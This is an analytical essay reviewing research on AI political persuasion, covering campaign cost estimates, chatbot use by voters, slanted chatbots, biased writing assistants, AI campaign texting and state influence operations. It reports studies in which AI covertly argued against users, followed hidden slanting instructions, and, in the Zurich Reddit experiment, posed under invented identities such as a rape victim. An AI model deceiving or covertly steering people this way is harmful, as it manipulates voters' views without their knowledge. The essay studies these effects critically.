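If chatbots keep half the effect they had in surveys, persuading one voter costs between $96 and $147, still at least 13 times the video's $7. The $7 may be too low because it uses the lasting effect of a three-minute video, while campaign advertisements usually run for 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot figures come from very few conversations. The unpaid trial had only 55, so chance alone makes the $74 figure uncertain by roughly $20 either way.

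Chen and colleagues describe their calculation as a bounding exercise, although they also call the video's 0.05 points their "best guess". It is useful as a bound because even with weak advertisements and chatbots at full strength, AI saves a campaign only a quarter to a half of the cost. The calculation doesn't show that AI persuades voters more cheaply. If the experts' median answer is right, using payments or advertisements to get people to start political conversations with a chatbot was probably a much more expensive way to gain support in early 2025 than buying video advertisements.

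The deflator also affects their conclusion that conventional campaigning is easier to expand. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people. At 0.05 points each, that would gain 21,000 supporters. The paid chatbot advertisement would gain almost as much per person targeted, about 0.044 points. The video has a clear advantage in scale only with a higher deflator, such as 14%, which would raise the gain from the same month of advertising to about 294,000 supporters.

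### Scarce attention

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and considers it harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change an existing view. These difficulties would limit helpful uses of AI persuasion as well as harmful ones. For example, a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories has no effect if believers never open it.

Ben Tappin, who co-led the *Science* experiments, has also urged policymakers to be "clear-eyed" about the limitations of AI persuasion as well as its potential, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). In the paper, Tappin, Hackenburg and their colleagues call voluntary engagement a "critical bottleneck". Long conversations full of information changed opinions most, but they take effort to follow, and many people have little interest in politics and plenty of other demands on their time. The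 researchers suggest that the conditions in which AI persuades best may be among the hardest to create outside a study.

They cite Chen and colleagues for this suggestion, so the two papers aren't independent evidence for it. The papers' direct evidence comes from the two advertising trials, which produced 157 conversations in total. The trials show that few people accept an invitation from a stranger's advertisement, but not how people would respond to a friend's recommendation, a chatbot they already use, or an argument about something that affects them personally.

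*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion would be difficult to produce even if AI use becomes widespread, because most people will probably still consume little political news. The paper argues that AI is likely to matter more by making it cheaper for less capable groups to produce content and monitor people, and by letting governments build their preferred narratives into the models. Governments that control a model wouldn't need to get people to join a political conversation, so scarce attention would limit them less than it limits a campaign.

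Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that participants in experiments read long paragraphs and trust the AI by default, whereas a canvasser has only a moment to get someone's attention. Tadepalli also infers from participants' willingness to take part that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This inference is weaker, because people join Prolific to earn money, so their participation is little evidence of how firmly they hold their views on immigration or housing.

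However, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study kept talking well past the two turns required for payment, which the researchers take as a sign that people found it engaging to discuss politics with an AI. If so, the main difficulty may be getting people to start.

But these were paid volunteers who had set time aside for a study. Some may have carried on because they thought the researchers wanted a proper conversation, or because, as regular participants on such sites, they were used to completing tasks. The paid trial on Meta suggests that money alone doesn't have the same effect. Chen and colleagues sent gift cards to 168 people, at least 66 of whom had written nothing. The extra turns in the British experiments show that people willing to start a political conversation will often continue it, but they don't show how many people are willing to start one.

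All campaigns struggle to get people's attention, so that difficulty alone doesn't make AI less dangerous than other methods. Advertisers get attention by interrupting something people already want to watch. But a conversation needs the person's cooperation for several minutes, and in the trials by Chen and colleagues this made each contact roughly 50 to 70 times as expensive as showing an advertisement.

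### What could loosen the limit

Cheaper AI would hardly reduce the cost of persuasion, since running the model accounted for only 5 cents of the $3.68 that a conversation cost in the unpaid trial. More persuasive AI would reduce it somewhat. The chatbots that Chen, Kalla and Le tested in August 2025 raised support for lower tuition fees by about 20 points, compared with 13 for the earlier ones. If the larger effect lasted as well as the earlier one, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48–$74 to $31–$48.

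Cheaper outreach could make a bigger difference. To match a video at $7 per persuaded voter, a conversation as persuasive as those in the survey would have to cost about 36 cents, a tenth of what it cost in the unpaid trial. Campaigns could use text messages, for example. In the 2026 midterm elections, one campaign's chatbots got replies from 1.7% of the voters they targeted, according to Tadepalli. That is more than four times the share who wrote to the chatbot in the unpaid trial, but at that reply rate each text would still have to cost no more than about 0.6 cents. Some replies may also be only requests to stop, rather than the start of a conversation.

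Campaigns could also pay people to talk, as researchers do. Offering a dollar in the March trial reduced the cost of a one-message conversation by more than a quarter, even though many recipients wrote nothing. A campaign could require several messages before paying, but people can type replies without considering the argument. Payment would also make the campaign's purpose obvious, and nobody has tested whether people resist persuasion more when a party, rather than a university, is paying them.

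Voice agents, which hold spoken conversations, could replace the callers in a campaign's phone bank and call far more people at once. Each call would be cheaper, but people would have no new reason to answer. Voice agents might also be less persuasive than written chatbots. In the 2026 comparison with champion debaters, the AI's lead disappeared when it had to write short messages at human speed. An agent that talks at a normal pace faces a similar restriction, though it would still cost much less than a champion debater.

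Attention could also become less of an obstacle if AI systems learned to attract it. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) counts seizing attention and building relationships as persuasive skills. By that standard, Linch places current AI between an average person and an average professional, because its visible reach and impact seem much smaller than its laboratory results would suggest. The judgement is largely subjective, but it implies that exposure is limited partly because AI systems are still bad at these skills, and that this limit could weaken as they improve.

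The most direct way to overcome limited exposure is to put the message in a chatbot people already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Whoever controls one of these chatbots could reach its users without buying advertisements or asking anyone to discuss politics.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot in an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations,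 while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. The result supports the argument from scarce attention, since people who used the chatbot for their own purposes changed their minds far less than people assigned to a debate. This difference appeared even though the open conversation came at the end of the experiment, so its effect had less time to fade.

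A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If a chatbot persuaded 1% of its 100 million users to switch sides on an issue, that would be a million people, compared with the 57,000 supporters in the national estimate for the paid advertisement. But Kalla's result is only weak evidence for an effect of even that size, because with three groups of about a thousand people each, 0.034 standard deviations is hard to distinguish from zero. Kalla's chatbot also argued against whatever each person believed, while an operator with a political aim would push everyone in the same direction and waste some effort on people who already agreed.

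Outsiders can sometimes get a chatbot to repeat their message without controlling the chatbot. Jessica Brandt describes a case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims. Brandt argues that this gave the story a credibility that no social media post could match. People who consult an AI tool have already chosen to give its answer their attention, so the video's makers didn't have to persuade anyone to start a conversation, but they still depended on voters asking about Talarico.

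## Influence on people who consult chatbots on their own initiative

Many voters now start political conversations with AI on their own. The argument from scarce attention doesn't cover them, because it depends on people having to be talked into these conversations. People who ask a chatbot how to vote are already paying attention and probably haven't decided yet, so a slanted answer reaches them when it can influence them most.

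This objection matters only if many people ask chatbots such questions and slanted answers can change the views of people who wanted information rather than a debate.

### How many people ask

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the general election of July 2024. Among those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or politics, which comes to 13% of eligible voters. According to the abstract, these conversations took place in the week before the election, but the survey question covered the previous four weeks. It also covered political issues in general, so the share who wanted help with their vote was probably smaller. In the same survey, only 9% named chatbots as a source they had used to find out about politics, compared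 with 54% for television and 36% for social media.

In the same survey, 87% of people who had used chatbots for political information thought the answers were accurate, and 62% thought they were politically neutral. About half believed that a chatbot had influenced their perspective.

By the 2026 midterm elections, about half of American adults used chatbots, and about 42% of users searched for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). But in a May 2026 poll of 1,892 voters, reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, only 15% planned to ask chatbots about politics, including 21% of voters under 35 and 8% of those over 65. Chatbots were still a minor source even for the younger group, 69% of whom said they would rely on social media.

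The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes voters who photographed or uploaded their ballots and asked Claude about them. One Californian, facing 61 candidates for governor, filled in the whole ballot in under half an hour. A Baltimore voter spent an hour on research, down from 20 hours the last time. These stories don't show how common the practice is, but they suggest that people want help with less prominent races. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots for these races, which get little news coverage. Field experiments found that campaigns persuade most easily in similar contests, where voters know little about the candidates or have no party label to guide them.

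### What chatbots tell voters

The main AI companies train their chatbots not to express political opinions, but users can still easily get a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Claude at first declined to tell a Los Angeles Democrat how to vote, but provided sources when she asked for progressive groups' views and strategic options. She wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the two-person mayoral runoff, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced. If Bass's place was already safe, a vote for Raman would have done more to keep Pratt out, so the advice may have been poor strategy even though it followed the voter's aims.

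In that case, and in most others the newspaper describes, the voter supplied the values and the chatbot found the match. This doesn't change people's goals, but the match depends on what information the chatbot can find. NPR reported that ChatGPT gave a West Virginian comparing Senate candidates a detailed list of the incumbent's positions on immigration, but noted that it had found less about the challenger's. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media.

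Chatbots have become much more accurate on practical questions about voting. In early 2024, reviewers judged more than half of chatbots' election answers inaccurate, PBS reported, and four of five chatbots wrongly said that Nevadans couldn't register in the last weeks before an election. States United's *AI and Elections* found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in late 2025, but none in early 2026. The tests covered nearly 1,000 answers in six closely contested states, according to CyberScoop. But the chatbots directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time.

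The results of other audits from 2026 look much worse. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) judged 29% of answers to general questions in English incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and thought 12% could mislead voters.

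The audits' results differ partly because they tested different things. A question about registration deadlines has an official answer, but many questions about politics don't. Forum AI's 90% also combines three kinds of failure, so an accurate answer with a poorly chosen source would count as a failure. A high error rate alone isn't evidence of persuasion, since errors that favour each side equally misinform voters without helping either candidate. A small lean repeated in millions of answers could help one.

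A chatbot's political lean is harder to measure than its accuracy because its answers depend on who asks. During the 2024 presidential campaign, MIT researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers. Fortune (2025) reported that the answers were sensitive to steering by the user. Another MIT project is studying answers about the 2026 elections. Its researchers told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias, but that voters should be wary of treating AI as neutral.

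### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined whether chatbots use persuasive techniques without being told to. They simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and artificial users, based on 40 questions from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and general explanations. Another model then labelled the techniques in the replies. It found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same questions.

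These numbers are less alarming than they sound. The most common technique, found in 69% of the chatbots' replies, was "logical appeal", which any answer that gives reasons might contain. The audit had no human participants, so it can't show whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

Poungpeth and colleagues found that everyday chatbot answers differ from the ones people receive in persuasion experiments. When the researchers told models to be persuasive, appeals to logic and selective framing became more common, while invitations to reflect fell by nearly 18 percentage points, to under 4% of replies. Experiments in which chatbots are told to win an argument may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary answers.

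### Chatbots compared with web search

Luettgau and colleagues tested the effect of ordinary chatbot answers in a study of 1,147 UK residents. Each participant researched two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), using either a chatbot or an internet search engine. Before and after the research, participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements on a seven-point scale. In both groups, agreement with true statements rose slightly and agreement with false ones fell slightly.

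Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots inform people as well as search does, but their data are also consistent with a moderate difference. On the scale of their statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26, and the difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends beyond that range in both directions.

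Participants also became more progressive on the issues they researched, by about the same amount whichever tool they used. The shift may therefore come from the information available on these issues rather than from political bias in the chatbots. If the experiment had included only chatbot users, the shift would have looked like evidence of such bias.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive, or to support whatever the user already believed, made no detectable difference to these results. This seems to contradict the large effects in persuasion experiments, but the design could have hidden an effect. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, and the main analysis averaged over both sides, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

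Chatbots also tend to shift towards their users' views, which may limit how many people they convert. In Jiang, Guo and colleagues' *Beyond One-Way Influence*, 266 people either read a statement opposing their view on a controversial topic or debated a chatbot told to oppose it. Participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. Participants also misjudged how much the chatbot had influenced them, so the British survey's figures on perceived influence deserve little weight. The experiment averaged fewer than a hundred people per condition, so it could have missed a shift of a few points.

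A chatbot that defers to its users may still affect politics by making them more certain of what they already think. Rafael Batista, who studies the societal effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". This effect would drive voters further apart instead of moving them all in one direction.

### Chatbots with a hidden slant

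In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots that leaned consistently to one side. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and told them only that they would use AI to complete some tasks. Hidden instructions gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, a liberal slant, a conservative slant or a neutral stance.

In the first task, people learned about two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. About 81% of participants' first messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of people wanted the chatbot's opinion. The slanted chatbots still shifted people's views. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction, compared with Democrats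 who used the neutral one. The liberal chatbot shifted Republicans in the liberal direction.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services. They submitted a first budget to the chatbot for comment, discussed it, and then submitted a final one. The table shows how the average budget changed when the chatbot's slant opposed the participant's party.

| Public service | Democrats with conservative chatbot (pp of budget) | Republicans with liberal chatbot (pp of budget) |
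|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In each case, people moved about 8% of the budget towards the chatbot's priorities between their first and final versions. These changes are not treatment effects, because people who used the neutral chatbot also revised their budgets. But most of the differences from the neutral group were statistically significant.

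The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but differed in emphasis. The conservative chatbot emphasised safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one emphasised fairness and investment in education. Fact-checking gives little protection against this kind of slant, because each consideration can be accurate and relevant.

About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, but their opinions and budgets changed about as much as those of the people who didn't. This is weak evidence that noticing bias doesn't protect people, because only about 100 people noticed it, and they may have been easier or harder to persuade than the others. People who said they knew more about AI than average were less affected in a few comparisons, but not consistently.

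The experiment partly resembles an election, where people often consult chatbots about unfamiliar races. But Fisher and colleagues chose the topics, required at least three messages, and measured opinions immediately afterward. The experiment therefore shows how a slanted chatbot can influence people who consult it, but not how often people do so or how long the effect lasts.

### Writing assistants

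An AI that finishes people's sentences can influence them without answering any question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by independent judges, and the writers' own opinions, as measured by a survey afterwards.

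*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, most of whom were unaware of the bias. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift. This is better evidence than the chatbot experiment on whether awareness protects people, because the researchers gave the warning themselves instead of comparing people who happened to notice the bias with those who didn't.

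The suggestions also changed attitudes more than reading the same kind of arguments did, probably because writers partly adopt an opinion by expressing it in their own text. If so, AI's influence can't come only from information density, since an autocomplete suggestion contains few facts. Autocomplete is also closer to manipulation than a debate is, because most people don't realise they are being influenced.

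### Accidental bias

A model can favour one political side without anyone intending it. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump when answering questions about their policies, and that five exchanges with a model could influence voters. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet trained on human feedback, cast fewer simulated votes for Biden, so the later training, which is meant to make models helpful, seems to have strengthened the lean.

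*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how such a lean affects readers. In the study, 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968, either taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. On related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, people who read GPT-4o's default summaries gave answers 0.10 points more liberal on a five-point scale than people who read Wikipedia's, or about 2.5 points out of 100.

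The finding is tentative, because the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when Shu and colleagues analysed each group separately. The comparison also can't show which text was slanted, since Wikipedia might lean the other way. But there are signs of a similar lean in the first task by Fisher and colleagues, where even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position on topics that liberals usually support.

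A shift of 2.5 points among 13% of an electorate would move average opinion by about a third of a point. This estimate assumes that everyone who asks about politics asks about the same issue and that the effect doesn't fade, so the true figure for any one issue is probably much lower. Regular use could raise it if the effects accumulate.

### Steering by owners and governments

A chatbot's owner can slant its answers with a few lines of instructions, as Fisher and colleagues did. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, summaries that GPT-4o was told to write from a liberal perspective moved readers 0.21 points on the five-point scale, about twice the effect of its default summaries. Summaries written from a conservative perspective moved readers 0.11 points the other way, and the shift was mainly among those who were already conservative.

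The clearest public case of changed instructions is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Shu and colleagues recount that it posted racist and antisemitic material in 2025 after the company altered its instructions to permit "politically incorrect" claims. The episode shows that an owner can quickly change what a chatbot tells all its users, but not that anyone's opinion changed. The press noticed at once because the output was so crude. A slant as mild as the one in the history summaries would be much harder to spot.

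Kalla's eight-week experiment is the main evidence that steering has little effect, since a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views barely changed those views. The results may differ from Fisher's partly because Kalla's users rarely raised the subject, while Fisher's participants had to discuss it. Neither experiment tested what happens when many people raise the same subject within a few weeks, as they do during an election.

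Television news viewers, like people who consult chatbots on their own initiative, choose their source. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News's launch in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. That is far more than the near-zero effect of campaign contact in general elections, and it suggests that slanted sources people choose to consult can change their votes. But news channel viewers probably take in much more political material than most chatbot users, so the estimate can't be used to predict the effect of AI.

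Governments can also try to influence chatbots they don't own by publishing material for them to find. Forum AI found that chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of answers about foreign policy, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Citing an outlet doesn't necessarily mean repeating its claims. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives roughly three quarters of the time, and Gemini identified one claim as part of a Russian disinformation campaign.

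### Paid placement

There is the least evidence about paid influence inside chatbots. States United found that the format of AI answers to voters was vulnerable to changes driven partly by commercial pressure, but this finding is about presentation, not paid political messages. Campaigns are already trying to influence answers without paying the AI companies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, strategists are publishing more material online in formats that chatbots seem more likely to draw on, such as bullet points.

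The likely effect of paid placement depends on where the message appears. An advertisement beside an answer resembles the online advertisements that had little effect in field experiments, and users can ignore it in the same way. An answer that a sponsor paid to change would be more like Fisher's slanted chatbot, and the user would already be reading it. Requiring a label might not remove the influence, since warnings failed to protect people who used biased writing assistants. But none of these experiments tested a sponsored answer, and people may be more suspicious of a message when they know a candidate paid for it.

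### Chatbots and the sources they replace

A biased or mistaken chatbot harms voters only if they would otherwise have learned from something better. Velez, who has studied AI's effect on voters, says most people won't spend hours researching their options at a county office. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that an internet search would have been better a year earlier, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students using a search engine debunked three quarters of false claims.

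In the experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, people who used a chatbot also finished their research slightly faster, in about 18 minutes compared with 20 for those who used search, and learned about as much. The models were from 2024 and mostly couldn't search the web, so current ones may do better. The comparison with search is also becoming less clear-cut, because search engines now show AI-written summaries, so a voter who avoids chatbots may still read an AI's answer.

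The most favourable evidence comes from Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, which describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Some used a chatbot voter guide based on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and others used whatever source they preferred. Those with the guide chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences, and they reported less hostility towards the other party and a stronger intention to vote.

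Helping voters find candidates who better match their preferences is a more meaningful benefit than a high accuracy rating. It is also a form of influence, since some people presumably chose differently because of the guide. The result doesn't carry over directly to ChatGPT or Claude, which draw on material from across the internet, including material from campaigns and governments. The guide's advantage may depend on using a source that candidates can't write.

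## AI persuasion used in live campaigns, forums and influence operations

Campaigns, researchers and governments have used AI to persuade people who hadn't volunteered for a study or asked a chatbot for advice. These cases avoid the main weakness of survey experiments, since nobody paid the audience to listen. But few had a control group, and without one it is hard to tell whether the AI changed anyone's mind.

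### A canvassing chatbot

*Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot on social media could reduce prejudice against transgender people. The researchers adapted the scripts from the original doorstep canvassing experiment. They prepared all of the chatbot's replies, such as a piece of information or a story about someone else's experience. Software identified the topic a person had raised, and the chatbot sent a matching reply.

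The estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. However, people dropped out of the groups at different rates, which can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose the chatbot group and the control group each have 500 people and an average tolerance of 50 out of 100. If 50 people who rate only 10 quit the chatbot group, the other 450 average about 54. The chatbot then appears to have raised tolerance by about 4 points, even though nobody's tolerance changed.

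Offer-Westort and colleagues also calculated how small or large the effect could be under different assumptions about the people who left. The range includes zero, so the trial doesn't establish that the chatbot worked.

A language model that writes its own replies might be more persuasive than a script. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The conversation about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations immediately afterwards. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be 3 points. However, the participants had volunteered for a study.

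### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta". Deltas therefore provide a public measure of persuasion among people who were not recruited for a study.

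*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, describes the team's method. The team randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of AI. The AI wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay of about 15 minutes.

| Who wrote the comment | What the AI had to work with | Share of comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
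|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | The post, and the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from earlier posts | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | The post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| "Community-aligned" AI | The post, and training on past comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The comparison between the three kinds of AI is the most reliable part of the result because assignment was random. Personal data added only about a point, which could easily be chance and is consistent with the small gains from personalisation in the British experiments. Training on successful human comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive, but that version used one model while the other two drew on three, so the training may not be the reason.

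The abstract's main claim is that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. This depends on a weaker comparison, because the researchers didn't assign human commenters to posts. The human rate is also easy to misread because it is per comment. If every post attracted 33 human replies and every poster awarded one of them a delta, the rate would be 3%, even though people had changed every poster's mind. Still, an AI comment was much more likely to win a delta than a typical human one, and the personalised AI did better than about 98% of the forum's most successful commenters.

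The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers counted only the 478 that weren't later deleted. If posters who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones exaggerate the AI's success. Deletions probably can't explain the whole result, though. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI won roughly 70 deltas, which is still 6.6% of all 1,061 posts. A poster can also award a delta for a single good point and keep the same overall opinion, and the researchers didn't measure whether any change lasted.

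The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and many people condemned it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the forum's users had not consented and that its rules banned AI-written comments. The AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

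A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before, as a study of whether AI could reduce political polarisation. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. The Decoder reports that the team then decided not to publish, and puts the total number of AI comments at 1,783.

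The false identities affect how to interpret the result, as well as whether the experiment was ethical. If posters awarded deltas because they believed an invented account of abuse, the AI was manipulating them, and the result is weak evidence of how well it argues. It may still be a good guide to what an influence operation could do, because such an operation would also be willing to lie.

Without a full paper, outsiders can't check how the deleted posts or the invented identities affected the result, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Posters on this forum also ask for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. The experiment is better evidence that AI comments can pass as human. The team reports that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments, and the accounts earned more than 10,000 "karma" points, Reddit's measure of reputation.

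### AI text messages to voters in 2026

In 2026, American campaigns began to use AI to hold text conversations with large numbers of voters. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes a system from one company, Convos. A campaign supplies the candidate's biography and policies, and the system sends voters a short text inviting questions. If someone replies, the AI answers from the campaign's material. At most companies, a person writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over only when the voter responds, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*.

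Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. Shortly before the November vote, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia, used AI texting although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

The best-documented case is the April 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. That share is small, but it is more than twice the share who wrote to the chatbot in Chen and colleagues' unpaid advertising trial.

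Another company, Vector Political, gave NPR higher figures. It said that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which implies that 0.5% to 2% of the people it contacts have a long conversation. But it also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or only about one per hundred texts. Both statements can be true if the company texts each person several times or doesn't count every reply as a conversation. All of these figures come from the company itself, which sells the service.

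Taylor won by a wide margin, and the chatbot is very unlikely to have been the reason. If the conversations raised support for her by 5 percentage points, they gained her about 500 votes. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the replies may have been requests to stop. The opening text could have mattered more than the conversations. Ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 experiment. If this one did the same among the 1.1 million people who received it, it brought out about 2,750 extra voters, though they wouldn't all have supported Taylor.

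The number of replies can't show how many people the chatbot persuaded, because those who answer may already support the candidate or may want to argue. A randomised trial could measure persuasion, but not by surveying people who did and didn't get the text. Spread across everyone who received a text, 500 votes is an effect of 0.045 percentage points, and detecting it with a survey would take nearly 20 million people in each group, far more than live in Wisconsin.

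Randomising people after they reply would be easier. The chatbot could argue for the candidate with half of them, and with the other half only answer practical questions about voting. With 5,000 people in each group, a 5-point effect would be easy to detect if most of them answered a later survey. Campaigns could run such a trial cheaply because the software already controls what each person receives.

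CBS News wrote that early research suggests AI texting can work, but the large published experiments can't show how many voters will answer an unexpected text.

Voters may also resent being contacted by AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The study varied whether a person or a chatbot made contact and whether the aim was to change the voter's mind. It reports that participants judged the contact less favourably when it used AI and when it aimed to persuade. However, people don't always act on their judgements of an imagined message. Andrew Missey, co-founder of Convos, told Campaigns & Elections that some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting an AI, though he called this evidence anecdotal.

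Campaigns in North Dakota and California have to disclose the AI in the first message, so any penalty would apply there from the start. Better AI also won't solve texting's other problems, such as that many voters already ignore political texts and that iPhones can now filter them out of the main inbox. Jessica Alter, who runs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told NPR that AI shouldn't be used to rescue "channels that people already hate".

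The texts may be useful to campaigns even if they persuade few people directly. About 1% of voters reply, and the AI records what each of them cares about, which campaigns use to plan later messages. This could help campaigns find voters who disagree on an important issue with the candidate they would usually support.

### State-backed influence operations

Governments that run covert influence operations don't publish their results, so outsiders mostly see how much material they produce, which AI has increased. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) notes that AI tools can expand the output of propaganda without making it less credible, citing research by Wack and colleagues (2025) on a state-backed operation whose output rose after it adopted AI. *Can AI persuade us?* (Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan) describes a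 China-linked operation that, according to reports from AI developers, used AI to write divisive posts for both sides of American politics.

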